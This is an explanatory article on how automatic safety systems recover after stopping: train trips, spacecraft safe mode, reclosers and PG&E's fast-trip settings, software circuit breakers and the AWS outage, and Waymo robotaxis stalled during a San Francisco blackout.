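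The European Train Control System (ETCS) calculates how far and how fast a train may go, and brakes the train if the driver exceeds either limit. Its strongest reaction is the train trip, which occurs when a train passes the end of its movement authority (its permission to run up to a given point) or receives certain emergency stop messages. On some stretches, a train also trips if it fails to read a balise, a transponder between the rails, where the track data list one, so a dead balise can trip a train even when the line is clear.

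The train returns to normal running in six steps.

1. **Brake.** The on-board computer applies the emergency brake, and the driver can't release it.
2. **Standstill.** The brake stays on until the train has stopped. The driver's display then asks for an acknowledgement.
3. **Acknowledgement.** The driver confirms the trip. The computer releases the brake and changes to a mode called Post Trip.
4. **Limited movement.** The train may not go forward. It may reverse a short distance, 200 metres unless the country has set another value, for example to clear a junction.
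5. **Restricted start.** The driver asks to start. On lines with radio-based ETCS, the control centre can send a new authority. Otherwise the driver proceeds in a mode called Staff Responsible and has to watch the line, with a speed ceiling of 40 km/h by default.
6. **Return to supervision.** When the train receives a valid authority, by radio or from balises further on, ETCS resumes full supervision.

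The driver's acknowledgement shows only that the driver is alert and knows the safety system has tripped. New evidence about the line ahead comes from the signaller, who can check which sections of track are occupied. European operating rules include a standard written instruction that the signaller uses to permit a driver to proceed after a trip.

The low speed in step 5 reduces the harm if the signaller is wrong. ETCS thus combines an independent check with a gentle restart, two of the remedies for a doubtful return. Restarting the train does not repair the cause, so a dead balise will probably trip the next train too, until a technician replaces it or the railway changes the track data.

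### Spacecraft safe mode

Safe mode is a restricted state in which a spacecraft must maintain enough electrical power, a stable temperature and the ability to receive commands from the ground, according to *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019). The spacecraft keeps its radio receiver, heaters and attitude control on, and points its solar panels at the Sun. It turns off everything else, usually including its science instruments and main propulsion.

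Radiation can trigger safe mode without damaging anything. A charged particle can flip a bit in a memory chip or processor, an event called a single-event upset. NASA's *Modeling of Radiation Effects on Spacecraft Hardware* distinguishes these recoverable upsets from destructive events, which ruin a component. The fault-protection software often can't distinguish them when they occur, because a corrupted value or an unexpected computer reset looks much the same in both cases, so it puts the spacecraft into safe mode. Sensitivity varies widely between designs. Mars Express, which dates from the 1990s, registers almost every burst of solar particles, according to ESA.

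NASA's Dawn probe went into safe mode in September 2014, after radiation disabled its ion engine. Behind the Black's *Chandra in safe mode* reports that controllers discovered this on 11 September and had the engine thrusting again on 15 September. The main antenna had also stopped working, so they had to use a weaker one, and each signal took 53 minutes to make the round trip. Resetting the computer fixed the main antenna. The safe mode was not strictly a false trigger, because the engine really had stopped, but a person on board could probably have ended it in minutes.

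New Horizons is a clearer example of a false trigger, of the same kind as Ariane's overflow. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the probe's closest approach to Pluto, a timing conflict in its commands overloaded the main computer. The probe switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode, although no component had failed. Controllers, whose signals took about four and a half hours each way, planned to resume science operations on 7 July.

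To recover a spacecraft, controllers on most missions re-establish contact (often at a low data rate), download the diagnostic data, look for the cause, and then turn the subsystems back on in sequence. They sometimes resume normal operations before they have a complete explanation. ESA's *Gaia status update* (2018) reports that the Gaia satellite returned to normal science after a thorough examination, while its team was still investigating the exact cause.

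Safe mode can also be dangerous if it leaves a spacecraft unable to survive until controllers make contact. In November 2006, Mars Global Surveyor entered safe mode in an orientation that exposed a battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, and NASA lost the spacecraft.

### How often it happens and how long it lasts

Travis Imken of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues built the main dataset for *Modeling Spacecraft Safe Mode Events* (2018). It contains 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. In *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (2018), Pujari fitted curves to about 180 usable intervals between events and 120 recovery times.

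These curves give roughly an 80% chance that a spacecraft will enter safe mode within 400 days of its launch or its previous event. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) puts the chance at 60% within 200 days.

For recovery times, a mixture of two Weibull distributions, a common family of curves for waiting times, fitted better than a single one. The chance that a spacecraft has recovered after t hours is

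F(t) = 1 − α exp[−(t/θ₁)^β₁] − (1 − α) exp[−(t/θ₂)^β₂],

with α = 0.41, θ₁ = 148 hours, β₁ = 1.15, θ₂ = 47.5 hours and β₂ = 1.53. About 59% of recoveries follow the faster curve, which has a mean of 43 hours. The other 41% follow the slower one, with a mean of about 141 hours. The split may reflect the difference between familiar faults and faults that need a long investigation, but the fit alone can't establish that.

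Pujari puts the chance of recovery within 72 hours at 74.5%, but these parameters give about 65% at 72 hours and reach 74.5% only at 96 hours. A safer summary is that the chance of recovery is about two thirds within three days and three quarters within four.

These curves give a mean recovery time of about 83 hours and a mean interval between events of about 247 days. By the formula for lost time, a typical spacecraft would spend about 1.4% of its time in safe mode, or five days a year. Engineers on the Kepler space telescope allowed for more, planning for the loss of up to 12 days of science a year, according to *Kepler experienced 'safe mode' event* (2010).

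The dataset can't provide a rate of false triggers because it sorts events by cause (environment, hardware, software, operations or unknown), not by whether the spacecraft was in danger. The recovery times are probably somewhat too long because, as Pujari notes, teams rarely documented them to the minute. They include the delay until the next scheduled contact, the investigation, human delays and the travel time of the command that ends the outage.

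The analysis also leaves out cascades, in which one safe-mode event leads to another. NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode twice during a single flyby of Jupiter on 4 April 2025, and its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby, according to SatNews (2025). Some recoveries take far longer than average. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode on 26 August 2009, for the fourth time that year, and stayed there for 104 days.

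Losing thrust for a few days can be much more serious than losing instruments for a few days on a quiet cruise. Ion engines are weak and have to run for weeks or months, so a spacecraft that stops thrusting drifts away from its planned path. In a simulated one-year flight to Venus under continuous thrust, Gereshes found that two interruptions were more likely than none. Planners therefore look for trajectories from which the spacecraft can still reach its target after an interruption. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) tests interruptions near the beginning, middle and end of a flight.

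### Sequences that resume without the ground

Waiting for a person is unacceptable when the mission depends on a few minutes. Cassini had to fire its engine on arrival at Saturn in 2004, or it would have flown past the planet. Its engineers suppressed the normal safe-mode response during the burn. If the main engine had failed, the on-board software would have switched to the backup engine and continued the burn.

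New Horizons had a similar arrangement for Pluto, running in "encounter mode" for the nine days around closest approach. After a fault, the software was designed to correct what it could and rejoin the planned sequence at the right point in time, without waiting for instructions. If the 4 July overload had happened during the flyby, the spacecraft would have missed most of the close observations during a three-day recovery.

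In both designs, the engineers changed the rule because staying stopped could now lose the mission, for example by missing Saturn, while continuing added little further harm. They had no better evidence that the spacecraft was healthy. The same reasoning would not justify letting a robot restart automatically because a factory is behind schedule, since the restart could harm a person.

### The command-loss timer

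A spacecraft waiting for commands from the ground cannot receive them if its receiver has failed. Engineers guard against this with a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever the spacecraft receives a command. If the timer runs out, the software treats the silence as a sign of a receiver fault. It may switch to a backup receiver, enter safe mode, or do both.

The timer fires wrongly when the receiver works but nobody has sent a command. This happened to Voyager 2 in April 1978, when controllers had not sent a command for about a week and the timer switched the probe to its backup receiver. A faulty component left that receiver unable to follow normal changes in radio frequency. The probe later switched back to the primary receiver, which soon failed for good. About a week later the timer expired again, this time correctly, and switched the probe to the backup receiver. Controllers learned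 to calculate the frequency that the faulty receiver could pick up, and have used that receiver ever since.

A longer timer setting makes such mistakes rarer but prolongs the silence after a real failure. The exit condition relies on better evidence than the trigger, because silence has several possible causes, while a command that arrives and decodes correctly is direct evidence that the receiver works. Controllers can also easily prevent a false trigger if they remember to send a harmless command before the deadline.

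### What waiting for a person costs

A manual reset takes up working time after every stop, including the needless ones. If a light curtain stops a machine 20 times in an eight-hour shift and each reset takes 30 seconds, the machine loses ten minutes, or about 2% of the shift. The operator also has to walk to the reset button 20 times, perhaps to find the cell empty each time, and so has a motive to tape over the sensor. One person responsible for many machines may also receive more requests than they can answer, as robotaxi companies have found.

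People sometimes disable safety mechanisms because they are inconvenient. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the rig's general alarm had been set not to sound automatically. He said managers did not want false alarms to wake the crew at night. Robot standards also take human convenience into account. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, reports that the 2025 standards include a "normal stop" partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

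One false trip can shut down a unit at a chemical plant or refinery for days. IEC 61511, the standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, requires designers to specify a maximum acceptable rate of false trips and how each safety function resets after a trip. The system holds the process in its safe state until someone resets it, unless the written safety requirements specify otherwise.

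Robot manufacturers tend to publish figures only for how often a safety stop might fail when someone needs it, and a buyer can't use these to estimate how often the robot will stop unnecessarily. For example, Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives the probability of a dangerous failure as about 3 in 100 million per hour for the emergency stop and 4 in 10 million per hour for the protective stop.

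In a process plant, removing the manual reset would save very little time. A hypothetical plant with 50 safety functions, each of which trips falsely once in 25 years, would have two false trips a year. If each restart takes two days, the plant loses four days a year, of which the resets might take 20 minutes. Nearly all the delay comes from heating, filling and stabilising the process again. Engineers save far more time by preventing false trips, for instance by requiring two of three detectors to agree, than by making the reset automatic.

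The light curtain is the harder case because the reset accounts for most of the delay. If the stops come from a routine task, the designer can move that task outside the guarded area. If sensors cover the whole area, automatic return may be acceptable under the risk assessment. Both remedies cost money, but they remove the operator's reason for defeating the safeguard. Keeping the manual reset and relying on discipline is cheaper at first, but it works only as long as operators tolerate the delay.

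Process plants also have an official way to bypass a protection, because technicians have to test and repair detectors while the plant runs. IEC 61511 requires procedures for these bypasses, along with other measures to keep the plant safe while a protection is bypassed. Operators can then see which protections are out of use and when they are due back in service, which they couldn't do if someone had unofficially disabled a sensor by taping over it.

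## Power-line reclosers and software circuit breakers that try to return on their own

Sending a person to inspect the system is wasteful when most faults disappear within seconds. For example, when wind pushes a branch against an overhead power line, current arcs through the branch and a switch cuts the power. The branch swings back or burns away long before a crew could arrive. Electrical engineers therefore built switches that restore the power automatically to test whether the fault has gone. Programmers later borrowed the idea and some of its vocabulary for computer services.

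### How a recloser works

A recloser is an automatic switch on a power line. When it measures the high current of a fault, it opens and cuts the power. It then waits, closes, and opens again if the fault is still there. After a set number of failed attempts it locks out and stays open until someone resets it. An arc heats the air until the air conducts electricity, and the wait lets the air cool and insulate again.

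The first opening is usually right, because current really is flowing where it shouldn't. The error would be to keep the power off after the fault has gone. A common rule of thumb among utility engineers is that 70 to 90% of faults on overhead lines are temporary. (Faults in underground cables are mostly permanent, so reclosing is much less useful there.)

Utilities choose their own settings. Suppose a recloser is set to try closing three times, and a branch falls across two wires. The recloser opens within a tenth of a second, waits half a second and closes. The branch is still there, so the recloser opens again, this time for five seconds. If the second try also fails, it waits 15 seconds and makes a third. By then the branch may have burned through and fallen, and the power stays on after about 20 seconds of interruptions. Otherwise the recloser locks out. Engineers often set the recloser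 to open more slowly on later tries, so that a fuse on the affected side street has time to melt and everybody else keeps their power.

Each failed attempt to restore power makes it more likely that the fault is permanent. In an invented example, 80 of 100 faults are temporary, and the recloser restores 70 lines on the first attempt, 7 on the second and 3 on the third. The chance that a fault is permanent is 20% before the first attempt, 67% (20 in 30) after one failure and 87% (20 in 23) after two. If a crew needs two hours for each line that stays off, the recloser cuts the crew's total time from 200 hours to about 40.

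The later attempts are much less worthwhile than the first. In this example, the first attempt restores 70 lines and sends current into a live fault 30 times. The second and third together restore only 10 more lines and send current into a fault another 43 times. These failed attempts do little harm beyond some equipment wear on a wet day in a town, but in dry grass any of the 73 could start a fire.

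### PG&E's lines that wait for a patrol

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, stopped restoring power quickly on lines where the fire risk is high. In 2021 it began to introduce Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings (EPSS), which make a line trip much faster than usual. The settings cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault, according to PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026). A crew then normally has to patrol the line for damage before anyone restores power.

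The settings covered 25,500 miles of line in May 2022 (PG&E, 2022). They now cover 46,000 miles and about 2 million customers, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026). Filsinger, a consultancy, monitors PG&E's safety under a contract arising from the company's bankruptcy, but many of its figures come from PG&E and it does not verify them all. PG&E decides once a day whether the fire risk on each line is high enough to turn on the settings, which then stay on for 24 hours.

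The table shows the number of fires that PG&E's equipment started, based on Filsinger's figures. California designates the areas where a power-line fire would be most dangerous as High Fire Threat Districts.

| Year | In high-threat districts | Of these, spread beyond 1 metre | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 182 | 116 | 714 |
| 2020 | 200 | 151 | 757 |
| 2021 | 208 | 132 | 1,174 |
| 2022 | 125 | 87 | 858 |
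| 2023 | 113 | 64 | 688 |
| 2024 | 147 | 95 | 864 |
| 2025 | 86 | 58 | 793 |

(PG&E's own count for 2025 is 57 fires that spread beyond a metre in these districts, the fewest on its record.)

PG&E credits the recent decline mainly to EPSS and to planned shutoffs in dangerous weather. It reports that the rate of fires on protected lines in high-risk conditions is 69% lower than before EPSS. On lines in high-threat districts with EPSS on, the company reports that the number of reportable fires was 72% below the 2018–2020 average in 2023 (PG&E, 2024) and 65% below it in 2024.

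Fires outside these districts make a rough control group. Between 2019–2021 and 2022–2025, the yearly average fell by 40% inside the districts and by only 9% outside them, so a general change in weather or reporting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But PG&E also buried lines and cut back trees during these years, concentrating on dangerous areas. Filsinger reports that the weather-adjusted rate had been falling steadily since 2017, four years before the first fast-trip settings. In an earlier compliance report, PG&E conceded that fewer fires show correlation and "not necessarily causation". EPSS probably prevented many fires, but 69% is too much to credit to it alone.

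Some customer interruptions that would have lasted seconds now last hours. The average customer in an EPSS outage waited 137 minutes in 2025, against PG&E's target of 165. Filsinger reports that average outage duration has fallen by 29% over the past few years, partly because PG&E added switches that confine an outage to a shorter stretch of line. The number of EPSS outages stayed roughly stable from 2022 to 2025. PG&E (2026) gives a similar average wait, 139.4 minutes, for all its 2025 outages of more than five minutes, but that average usually wouldn't include interruptions ended by a successful reclose, because they are shorter.

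These hours without power can be dangerous for people who depend on electricity for medical equipment, air conditioning in extreme heat, or a well pump. In July 2022, five organisations, including several community energy suppliers and a group representing rural counties, asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for rules on fast-trip settings. Disability advocates, local governments and an energy-storage association supported the request, and the state's three large utilities opposed it. The commission held a workshop in 2023 and closed the wider proceeding in December 2024. CPUC's *SED Monthly Performance Report* (2026) acknowledges that the commission's formal guidance on the settings has been limited, and that utilities can't warn customers before these outages.

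The CPUC requires PG&E to report every month on how long each outage lasted, its cause if known, and how many vulnerable customers it affected. It also asked about efforts to restore power within 60 minutes. PG&E explains in its *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) that its 60-minute target is for responding to an outage, not ending it, whereas recoverability depends only on how long it takes to restore power.

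### How many trips were needed, and how good the patrols are

Nobody knows exactly how many EPSS trips are false triggers. According to Filsinger, PG&E found no cause for 31.9% of the outages in 2025. A branch or a bird may have touched the line and been gone before the patrol arrived, in which case the trip was correct. PG&E's own planned work accounted for another 13.7%. Many of these are probably false triggers, since switching work can set off the fast settings without any damage to the line.

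PG&E also uses Downed Conductor Detection, which looks for the faint arcing of a wire lying on the ground, which an ordinary fault detector can miss. It tripped lines 217 times in 2025, and after investigating, PG&E judged that 45 of these trips had probably prevented a fire. The other 172, about four in five, brought no benefit that PG&E could identify, as one would expect when a sensitive detector looks for a rare danger. These trips were not necessarily false, because a fallen wire can be dangerous without being about to start a fire.

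A patrol provides independent evidence that an automatic reclose lacks, but it can miss faults. Filsinger reviewed 39 investigations of fires from March to September 2025 and found that PG&E attributed five of the fires to restoring power while vegetation was still causing a fault. In its own review of the year's investigations, PG&E counted three cases in which a patrol missed the fault and the line then started a fire. The company has ordered extra training and is looking for ways to make complicated circuits easier to inspect. It also sees promise in line-mounted sensors called Gridscope, which can reveal a problem before anyone restores power. At the end of 2025, these sensors covered only 5% of its lines in high-risk areas.

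PG&E is now cautiously bringing back the trial return. In 2025, three of its divisions tested a tool that gives crews updated weather information during the 24 hours the settings are on. If rain has lowered the fire risk, for instance, the crew may turn the power back on without first patrolling the line. If the line trips again, they patrol it as usual. PG&E counted 11 successful uses. Two restored power in under five minutes, and the other nine averaged about 21 minutes.

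The tool checks whether a wrong return would still do much harm, but it provides no new evidence about the fault. The rule for weighing that harm against the drawbacks of waiting supports using it. The saving is less certain, because Filsinger does not report how many attempts failed, and 11 is a small number.

On the most dangerous days, PG&E is moving in the opposite direction. On ten circuits in 2026, it is testing settings that cut power with no deliberate delay. PG&E expects these settings to reduce the energy of a fault by up to 55%, but they could black out more customers, so it is adding sensors and on-call staff to shorten the outages.

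### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker protects a program that depends on another service, such as a shop's website that asks a payment service to charge a card. If the payment service stops responding, every waiting customer ties up part of the website's memory, and soon the whole site may fail. The breaker stops the calls and returns an error immediately, which also gives the payment service a chance to recover. Michael Nygard popularised the design in his 2007 book *Release It!*

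The breaker has three states. As in electrical engineering, "closed" means that traffic flows.

- **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker counts how many fail.
- **Open.** The breaker rejects every call at once, without contacting the service.
- **Half-open.** After a wait, the breaker lets one or a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again.

Hystrix is an influential library that Netflix wrote and no longer develops. By default, its breaker opened when at least half the calls in ten seconds had failed, provided there had been at least 20. It then waited five seconds and sent a single trial call. The minimum of 20 protects against false triggers. If a healthy service fails 5% of calls at random, a breaker that opened when either of just two calls failed would have a nearly 10% chance of opening. With 20 calls, at least ten have to fail, and the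 chance is about 1 in 90 million. This assumes that calls fail independently, which is rarely true in a real network.

Many designs increase the wait after each failed trial. If the first wait is five seconds and each later one is twice as long, the trials come 5, 15, 35 and 75 seconds after the breaker opens. A service that recovers after 60 seconds gets its traffic back at 75 seconds. With a fixed five-second wait, traffic would return about 15 seconds sooner, but the breaker would send 12 trials instead of four. If the trigger was false and the service was healthy all along, both versions restore traffic after five seconds.

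Doubling the wait can add a delay as long as the outage itself plus the first wait, so a service that comes back after an hour could sit idle for nearly another hour. Programmers therefore usually cap the wait, for example at one minute. They also add a random amount to it, because otherwise a thousand copies of a website that opened their breakers together would all send their trial calls together.

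One successful trial call is weak evidence that the service can handle a thousand calls a second. A service that still fails half its calls passes a single trial half the time, and the breaker then closes and soon opens again. Requiring five successes in a row reduces the chance of passing to about 3%. This is a form of hysteresis, which vehicle controllers also use when switching between a backup and the main controller. Five trial calls still don't test the service under load, so careful designers also have the breaker restore traffic gradually.

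### Retries that keep a system down

Programs often retry failed calls even without a circuit breaker, and enough retries can prevent a service from recovering. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this kind of collapse, in which an event such as a brief network fault pushes a busy system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the event ends. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) found that such failures had caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. Retries were the most common feedback loop.

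A small calculation shows how the loop works. Let a service handle K calls per second, let users make L new calls per second, and let every failed call be retried r times. In normal operation nothing fails, and the service copes as long as L is below K. During a collapse, calls wait in the queue until the callers give up, so the service spends its time on answers nobody is waiting for. The load is then L(1 + r), and the service can recover only if

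L < K / (1 + r).

With K = 1,000, L = 800 and one retry per call, the load during a collapse is 1,600, well over capacity. Even if the original fault lasted only ten seconds, the service stays down until demand falls below 500. Limiting each call to one retry is therefore not enough. It is better to limit total retries, for instance to 10% of the original traffic. The load then peaks at 880, and the queue drains without intervention.

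AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a similar collapse in October 2025, although it doesn't use the term "metastable". Late on 19 October, Pacific time, two automatic processes interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 the next morning, but EC2, which rents out virtual servers, still couldn't start new ones.

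EC2's management software must hold a current "lease" on each physical machine before it can start a virtual server there. It needs DynamoDB to renew leases, so many expired during the outage. When the database came back, the software tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. At 4:14 engineers began limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, three hours after the original fault had ended.

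The restarts worked because they removed the backlog. An automatic limit could have removed it earlier, and AWS plans to limit incoming work in another part of EC2 based on the length of its queue. It is also building tests of how the lease system recovers.

### Health checks that removed healthy servers

The backlog in EC2 then set off a protective mechanism in another service, AWS's Network Load Balancer. The load balancer spreads traffic over many servers and regularly checks whether its own machines and the customers' servers behind them are working. If one fails a check, the load balancer stops sending traffic to it until the next successful check.

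From about 5:30, new virtual servers started before EC2 had finished connecting them to the network. The health-check system put them into use anyway, and some checks failed even though the load balancer's machines and the servers behind them were healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, so the load balancer kept removing healthy capacity and bringing it back. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, each return relied on the same check that had wrongly removed the server.

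The flapping also increased the load on the health-check system until it slowed down. The delays triggered automatic failover, a stronger protection that takes a whole availability zone (a separate group of data centres) out of service for a load balancer. Customers whose remaining zones couldn't carry the traffic saw more connection errors. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and at 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover. All the healthy capacity came back into use, and the connection errors stopped.

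After the failover was switched off, no automatic mechanism would have moved traffic away from a zone that had really failed until engineers turned it on again at 2:09 in the afternoon. Switching it off was still sensible, because false triggers were causing an actual outage and a second failure was only a possibility. But it took people nearly three hours after the first alert to do so.

During the same outage, Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, also automatically tried to replace machines whose login credentials had expired. The repair depended on new EC2 servers, which were unavailable, so the affected databases stayed locked halfway through it. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB's address was back.

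The bypass on AWS's customer-support site failed for a different reason. The site checks each visitor's account with another system, and its designers had set it to skip the check if that system returned an error. During the outage the system returned wrong data instead, so the site blocked legitimate customers. The Lufthansa crew had the same problem with their frozen vanes, which kept sending plausible numbers.

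### Limiting attempts, flapping and lost capacity

A limit on retries keeps them from doing too much damage, whether through arcs on a power line or extra calls to a struggling service, but it does not necessarily stop flapping. Many reclosers reset their count once the power has stayed on for perhaps 30 seconds, so a branch that touches the line once a minute would never bring the recloser to its limit. To catch this, the recloser also has to count its openings over a longer period, such as an hour.

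Hysteresis stops this kind of switching, but it can settle on the wrong state. If the load balancer had required three successful checks in a row before returning a server, a healthy server whose checks alternated between passing and failing would have stayed out of use permanently. If it had instead required three failures in a row before removing a server, that server would have stayed in service, but a server that had really failed would have received traffic for two more checks. The better choice depends on whether losing a healthy server does more harm than sending traffic to a broken one.

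Lockout stops further attempts when they are unlikely to succeed. It keeps a recloser from feeding power to a broken wire all night and alerts the utility that someone has to inspect the line. Lockout works poorly when a false trigger affects many units at once. If a shared fault locks out a hundred healthy servers, a person has to restore them all, and the service may be down in the meantime.

AWS's planned remedy is to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a failover. Suppose a service runs in three zones, each able to carry half the traffic. With one zone gone, the other two can just carry the load, but losing a second would leave half the users without service. If the load balancer can remove only one zone, the service keeps running even when the checks are wrong about all three. If two zones really have failed, some traffic will still go to a broken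 one, but removing it would not have helped much, because the remaining zone could not have carried the load.

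## Robotaxis that stopped and waited in San Francisco and Wuhan

A software circuit breaker can test a doubtful service with one trial call because little is lost if the call fails, but a robotaxi can't test a junction this way because a failed crossing is a crash. Robotaxi companies therefore employ remote staff in operations centres. When a car's software can't determine whether to proceed, the car waits and requests help, and a staff member looks at its surroundings and tells it whether to go on. This can take only seconds, and nobody has to travel to the car. The arrangement depends on few cars requesting help at once. In San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of cars had reason to request it on the same evening. In Wuhan in March 2026, more than 100 cars stopped together, for a reason that nobody has made public.

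### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then cross in turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In some cases, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote agent before crossing and stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

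Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with the CPUC, which also licenses robotaxi services. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for about five hours the cars handled the failures without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above usual, and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions with failed signals on streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., directed the cars to park or return, and resumed the next day except where the power was still off.

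The request for confirmation was a safety mechanism to keep cars from driving into a junction at the wrong moment. Many of the requests were probably false alarms, since the cars were already able to cross and did so thousands of times. But a junction full of confused drivers can be dangerous, and no published record shows what conditions each waiting car faced.

### What 1,593 stops can show

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about 1.9 per car. The CPUC calls a stop of that length a "stoppage event" if the car can't proceed without outside help. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on autonomously. After the rest, someone had to fetch the car, though some of these cars had already parked out of the way of traffic.

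SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a hearing on 2 March 2026. That figure probably refers to stops rather than individual cars, because it is almost twice the number of cars Waymo had in the area. SFCTA also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with the filing because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

Waymo's total includes cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle, as well as those stopped by dark traffic signals. The company gives no breakdown by cause.

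The count also can't show how many of the cars needed help. A log may record that a car requested help, waited, received an answer and drove on, but it doesn't show whether the car would have moved anyway, for instance once the traffic ahead had cleared. Waymo concedes in a footnote that, without an expert's review of each stop, people can't always be certain that the remote assistance was necessary. The 96% is therefore the share of stops that ended without anybody having to collect the car, not the share that were false triggers or the share that a remote agent resolved.

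The most important missing figure for assessing recoverability is how long the stops lasted. At a minimum of two minutes each, the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote operator looks after, or when the company would have more capacity to respond.

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo reported two cases in which first responders moved a car themselves. City officials told the hearing that moving the cars was not first responders' job. Waymo's representatives agreed and apologised for the disruption.

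The rule for when a stopped car should start moving again compares the harm of moving wrongly with the harm of staying stopped. On an ordinary evening, a robotaxi that waits 30 seconds at a junction only delays its passenger, but the same wait does much more harm if the car is blocking a fire engine. A car that waits for an answer however long it takes in effect treats the harm of waiting as constant, but on 20 December that harm grew by the minute.

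### How the waits grow

An example with invented numbers shows why the trouble can start abruptly. A company has 600 cars on the road, and its remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request per hour of driving, so the staff receive about 10 requests a minute and cars hardly wait. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car sends one request per 15 minutes of driving. At first the staff receive 40 requests a minute, twice as many as they can answer.

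| Minutes after the lights fail | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 4 minutes |
| 15 | 190 | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 259 | 13 minutes |
| 60 | 295 | 15 minutes |

A car that sends a request just over two minutes after the failure waits two minutes for a response, long enough for the CPUC to count it as a stoppage. The queue levels off at 300 cars because waiting cars don't reach more dark signals, so they send no new requests. At that point, half the fleet is stopped in the road at any moment, even though the staff are working at full speed and every car can drive.

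The final wait follows from the fleet's size and the staff's speed. Let N be the number of cars, A the number of answers per minute, and m the minutes a car drives between requests. If each request leads to a wait of W minutes, a car asks once every m + W minutes, and the whole fleet makes N / (m + W) requests per minute. In a steady state this must equal A, so

W = N / A − m,

or roughly zero if the result is negative. In the example, W is 600/20 − 15, or 15 minutes. On a normal day, with m at 60, the result is −30 and there is no lasting queue. (Requests that happen to arrive in bunches still cause short waits.)

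By the same formula, increasing staff by half would raise A to 30 and cut the wait to five minutes, which is still too long at a junction. Taking 400 of the 600 cars off the road would end the queue, and so would restoring the usual rate of one request per hour. These last two remedies reduce demand, which is easier in an emergency than finding trained staff. They also work better when the company acts early, because a backlog has already built up by the time people on the street complain.

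Real queues can be worse than the model because cars get in each other's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are lined up at a junction and staff answer the front car's request last, the four cars behind it can't move until then, even though their requests have been answered. Before Waymo explained the jams, Smith suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning such requests were inadequate, and that a poor system could create spiralling delays. Waymo later described a backlog, which is consistent with his suspicion, but the company has not published how it ordered the requests.

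### Fewer requests and an earlier warning

Waymo's two main changes deal with surges in requests from its cars about dark traffic signals. A sudden rise in these requests now sets off an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there take it into account and send fewer requests. At the hearing, Waymo said it had also adjusted its driving software, trained its emergency hotline staff and set up a way to rank urgent problems.

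Marking the region is the better of the two main changes, because it provides evidence that a car at a single junction lacks. A dark signal might mean a local fault, a camera problem or a power cut, and knowing that the whole district has lost power removes most of the doubt. Somebody has to supply the information just once for it to reach every car. However, the mark doesn't show whether a particular junction is clear, so the car still has to judge that for itself, with one check fewer than before.

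The alert may lead Waymo to suspend the service earlier. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the company should have suspended it as soon as its cars had problems. He called the event an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. On Waymo's timeline, that would have brought the suspension forward by less than an hour. If Waymo had suspended the service at noon, when the first lights failed, passengers would have lost five hours of working service. A suspension is also a protective mechanism that can be triggered wrongly, so a rising queue is a better trigger for it than a power cut alone.

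Neither change helps much if the cars lose contact with the company. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, and Smith noted that a blackout that took down the wireless networks would have left the cars with no remote help. A car that can't get remote help needs a fallback, such as crossing cautiously under the four-way-stop rule or moving to the kerb after a set time. Waymo's cars count as Level 4, meaning they need no human driver within their permitted area and conditions. Smith argues that, legally, Level 3 may be the more accurate label if a car simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, since it then depends on a person to complete the driving task.

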